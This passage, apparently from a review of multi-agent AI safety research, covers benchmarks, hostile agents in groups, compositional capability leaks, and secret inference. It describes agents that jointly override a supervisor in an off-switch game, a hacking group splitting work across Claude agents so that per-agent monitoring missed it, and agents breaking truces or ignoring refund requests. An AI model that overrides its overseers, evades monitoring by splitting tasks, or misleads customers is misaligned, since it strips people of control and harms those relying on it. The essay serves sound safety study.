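*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined a broader collection of 40 tests published up to March 2026. In 13 of them, the danger came from hostile content in the agent's surroundings, and in only 9 did it come from interaction between agents.

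Security researchers make a different simplification. Nearly all the audited evaluations fixed the group's membership in advance, and the two exceptions let agents start new agents only under a single administrator. A test that begins with a saboteur already in the group can't show whether the group would have admitted it, how trust in it would have changed or whether anyone could have withdrawn its access. These questions matter most when the agents belong to people who don't know each other.

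Research on teamwork therefore largely assumes benign agents, but security research does not. Developers' safety tests fall in between. An operator can learn from system cards how well a model works in a team and how it handles a hostile web page, but little about how it handles a hostile agent.

### How often agents with different owners meet

The largest figure comes from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. But many of them probably shared an owner, since security researchers counted roughly 88 agents for each of the 17,000 owners they could identify.

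Even 17,000 owners are enough for agents with different owners to meet constantly. But a registered agent may do little unless a person prompts it. In *Agents of Chaos*, people initiated most of the agents' actions. The software could wake an agent every half hour or at set times to work alone, but the agents rarely used this, even when told to act autonomously. Moltbook's figures are also weak evidence about dealings that involve money or access, since an agent can post on a forum without committing its owner to anything.

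The evidence on dealings between agents with different owners is still limited to conflicting accounts from Reid and colleagues and the Agentic AI Foundation. Neither group counted how often these dealings happen.

A system can also contain agents that aren't benign without admitting any from outside. Hidden text can make a benign agent act against its owner, and the agents in the 2026 incidents all worked for the organisations that were testing them. So p is above zero even for a company that runs every agent itself, but the available figures are too limited to estimate it.

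### The same system with and without a hostile member

Many alarming results can't show that a hostile agent increases harm, because the researchers never ran the same system without one. The table gives four comparisons from earlier sections in which researchers ran the system both with and without a hostile agent.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | No hostile party | With a hostile party |
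|---|---|---|---|
| *Believed but Not Said* | Honest agents that ended on a false answer (%) | 0.6 | 44.8 |
| *Persuasion from Within* | Accuracy of honest agents (%) | 68.9 | 25.4 |
| Anand and Pappas | Runs in which honest agents agreed (out of 10) | 7 | 1 |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues, central host | Crimes in five runs | 0 | 71 |

Every comparison shows a large effect, but only the crimes clearly represent harm to someone, and those took place in a simulated town whose host the researchers had programmed to cheat. A wrong answer or a failure to agree is only poor performance until somebody acts on it. These experiments therefore show that hostile members can greatly impair a group's judgement, but not that they cause large losses to owners.

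The effect also depends on what the hostile member can influence. In all four experiments, the hostile member could change what the others believed, decided or were allowed to do. In Terrarium, where the hostile member had far less influence, the joint score barely changed.

Evidence about merely self-interested agents is mixed. In the construction negotiation, a greedy agent lowered the success rate for every model only when that agent also had a veto and made the final proposal.

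Research on agents with differing risk profiles lacks a suitable comparison. Okada and colleagues compared cautious agents paired with a bold partner to cautious agents working alone. They did not include pairs of cautious agents, so part of the extra risk may come from having any partner.

### When interaction is the cause

Even if a hostile agent makes a system less safe, the cause may be a weakness that testing one agent alone would have revealed. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure.

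| Role of interaction | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure is much the same without interaction | Hidden text in a review makes Maria's assistant buy the wrong machine |
| Amplified | One agent could fail this way, but interaction makes the failure more likely or more damaging | Her assistant passes the text on to her relatives' assistants |
| Created by combination | The failure appears only when agents or steps combine | One agent reveals Maria's address and another reveals when she will be away |
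| Inherently multi-agent | The failure concerns a relation between agents | Two shops' assistants fix prices |

Researchers can test whether a group inherited a failure or amplified it by giving a single agent the same task and attack. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations where this comparison would have been informative, but only six included it. The other 15 tested only groups, so they show that an attack works on a group but not whether the group made the failure worse.

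To study price-fixing, researchers need to keep the group and change the link between its members, because a single agent can't fix prices and so can't serve as the comparison. The Liar's Bar experiment did this by comparing games with and without a secret channel. Of 36 evaluations that called for this kind of comparison, 12 made one. Some evaluations also called for a comparison with a single agent.

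Interaction between agents has increased harm in some tests and reduced it in others. In the browsing tests by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-4o teams with two specialists completed more harmful tasks than a single agent, while an orchestrator with one worker completed fewer. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone. He also reports an Anthropic test in which coordinated swarms found about as many software flaws as individual agents that processed the same amount of text. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where acting in parallel leaves defenders less time to respond.

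The premise that interaction between agents explains the extra harm is therefore true of some systems but has not been tested for most. Three further results are relevant because they concern failures that testing each agent separately would miss.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves that two agents can together do something forbidden that neither can do alone. The proof needs only three capabilities. Suppose u₁ is the ability to read customers' medical records, u₂ is the ability to email people outside the company, and f is the forbidden ability to leak the records. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible.

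Neither an agent with only u₁ nor one with only u₂ can reach f, so checking each agent separately would clear both. But together they have both u₁ and u₂, so they can reach f.

The failure depends on a rule that requires two capabilities at once. If each capability followed from a single other one, one member of the pair could already reach anything the two could reach together. An engineer who draws the system as arrows from one capability to another will therefore miss the danger.

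Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. He examined 900 records of agents using several tools and found that about 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most of these steps are harmless, like booking a flight only after checking both the price and the visa rules, so the figure doesn't measure how often safe agents become unsafe together.

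The theorem also suggests a better check, in which an owner lists the smallest forbidden combinations of capabilities in advance and then sees whether the agents' pooled capabilities include any of them. Making the list can take an impractical amount of computation for a large system, but each later check is quick. When the agents have different owners, however, there may be nobody who knows all the agents' capabilities.

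A single agent with both capabilities would be just as dangerous as the pair. The proof shows that a group can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own, but not that a group is more dangerous than one agent with the same capabilities.

Attackers have already exploited this gap. Anderson describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the hostile party was the user, a hacking group known as GTG-1002. The group used Claude to divide the work into tasks that looked harmless. Other Claude agents, each given only its own task, carried them out, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the pattern. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent's actions separately fails against this kind of attack.

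### Harmless answers that reveal a secret

Information can combine in the same way. Suppose one company agent has the record linking John to his customer number, another has a record of that customer buying a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and a third has John's claims history, which shows no claim for a heart condition. Each record reveals little by itself, but together they suggest that John is worried about an undiagnosed heart problem.

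Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this in 119 scenarios. They divided the facts so that no agent could reveal the secret alone, then had a hostile agent question the others one by one. They also tested harmless questions that required combining facts in the same way, since a company might have good reason to link its records.

In the basic version, the answering agents reasoned step by step but didn't know which combinations were sensitive. In another version, they had a list of sensitive combinations and a shared record of every question and answer. They voted on every request, and any one of them could block it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the questioner worked out the answer.

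| Model answering | Secrets, basic version | Harmless facts, basic version | Secrets, with voting | Harmless facts, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 68.9 | 13.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 65.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 29.5 | 63.6 | 12.0 | 66.3 |

In the basic version, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave away secrets exactly as often as harmless facts. The study counts a secret as blocked whenever the questioner fails to infer it, so many of the blocked cases may have been ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate protection. GPT-5 did distinguish between secrets and harmless facts.

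The list alone barely helped Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still revealed secrets in about two-thirds of cases. With voting, secrets leaked much less often and the questioner obtained slightly more of the harmless facts. Interaction between agents therefore caused the leaks but also helped to reduce them. The remedy would be harder to use among agents with different owners, because they would have to show one another their records.

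Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan. A real attacker would have to devise one, and so might succeed less often. They also didn't test the case where one agent holds all the facts. That agent could notice the dangerous combination more easily, but it could also reveal everything in one reply.

### Agents that stop waiting for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) showed that two agents that are each corrigible alone can override their supervisor when they work together, even when they have the same goal.

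In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm. Each agent can launch its campaign, cancel it or ask the marketing manager, who knows the true profit of each option but sometimes chooses badly. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's, each with a standard deviation of 1.

An agent that asks gains from the manager's knowledge but risks the manager's mistakes. For the error rate in this example, asking is at least as good as the alternatives if

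|μ| ≤ σ²/2,

where μ is the profit the agent expects its action to add and σ² is the variance of that profit. If the other campaign won't run, μ is 0.48 and the limit is 0.5, so each agent asks.

Now suppose the second agent launches its campaign. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the total profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the profits each would make alone. Launching the first campaign therefore changes the total by

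0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂).

The first agent expects this to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. If its uncertainties about the two campaigns are independent, the variance is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32, and the limit falls to 0.16. The expected value is above this limit, so the first agent launches without asking. It avoids asking because a manager might then run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

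The second agent reasons the same way, so both override the manager. If the agents don't choose at random, this is the only outcome in which neither would gain by changing its decision.

The problem disappears if the profits add up. Each campaign then contributes the same amount whatever the other agent does, so agents that would ask when alone also ask in a group of any size. But a small departure from this can bring the problem back. If running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would expect it to add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5.

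The problem can arise without rivalry, and rivalry doesn't always make it worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two rival nations' agents responding to a cyber threat. Each nation gains 6 if both agents wait for approval and 3 if both act without waiting. Each agent does what it expects the other to do, so the safe outcome, in which both wait, is stable. The advertising agents share a goal but have no stable safe outcome.

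These are theoretical results for two agents that decide simultaneously and can't communicate. Language models may behave differently, and talking first might let them agree to wait. The results also depend on the manager making mistakes, because asking a manager who always chose correctly could never lower the expected profit. Better human review could therefore make agents more willing to accept it.

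Neither Spera's proof nor the advertising example requires a hostile party, and in the privacy tests every agent that gave away facts was honest. Researchers who study benign agents can therefore find these failures if they test whole groups. An operator who tests each agent separately will miss them, whether or not the agents mean well.

### Why the danger may be smaller than some studies suggest

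Of the 40 tests that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 ran in simplified sandboxes and only five used realistic isolated computers or live systems. The more realistic tests generally reported higher rates of unsafe behaviour than simpler tests of similar risks, which is some evidence that artificial settings don't exaggerate the danger. But the tests differed in other ways too, so realism may not be the cause. The simplest methods can produce false alarms. When a language model imitated the tools in one test, 31.2% of the reported failures were not real.

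Attack success rates are also confusing because they depend on what researchers count. Suppose an attacker targets a team of five agents ten times, takes over one agent in six of those runs and causes a harmful action in two. The success rate is 60% if researchers count runs with a takeover, 12% if they count agents taken over and 20% if they count runs that ended in harm. Yang and colleagues found 13 evaluations that calculated a success rate, but these defined attempts and successes differently. A reader who compares the highest figures from several studies may get an exaggerated impression.

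Model rankings also differ from one safety test to another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four tests, which covered harmful requests, prompt injection and goals pursued against the rules. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. A model's good result on one test is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on the others, and probably also of how it would behave towards other agents, which none of the tests measured.

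Some of the largest effects also come from older or smaller models. GPT-5 leaked far fewer secrets than the other two models in the basic privacy test, and Mythos 5 agents with incompatible orders nearly always reached a truce. If this trend continued, many published rates would overstate the danger from current models.

The trend isn't steady, though. TechRepublic reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 set a record in the vending test while breaking truces with its rivals and ignoring requests for refunds. Greater ability can also remove an accidental protection. Li and colleagues cite a test of web agents in which attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete what the attacker wanted. The researchers who ran the test called this "security by incompetence". A more capable agent that was equally easy to redirect would do more damage.

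The most dramatic cases are poor evidence of how often harm occurs. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers looked for failures in a system that ignored the software's security advice, and OpenAI had switched off several safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Such cases can still reveal risks that earlier estimates underrated. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.
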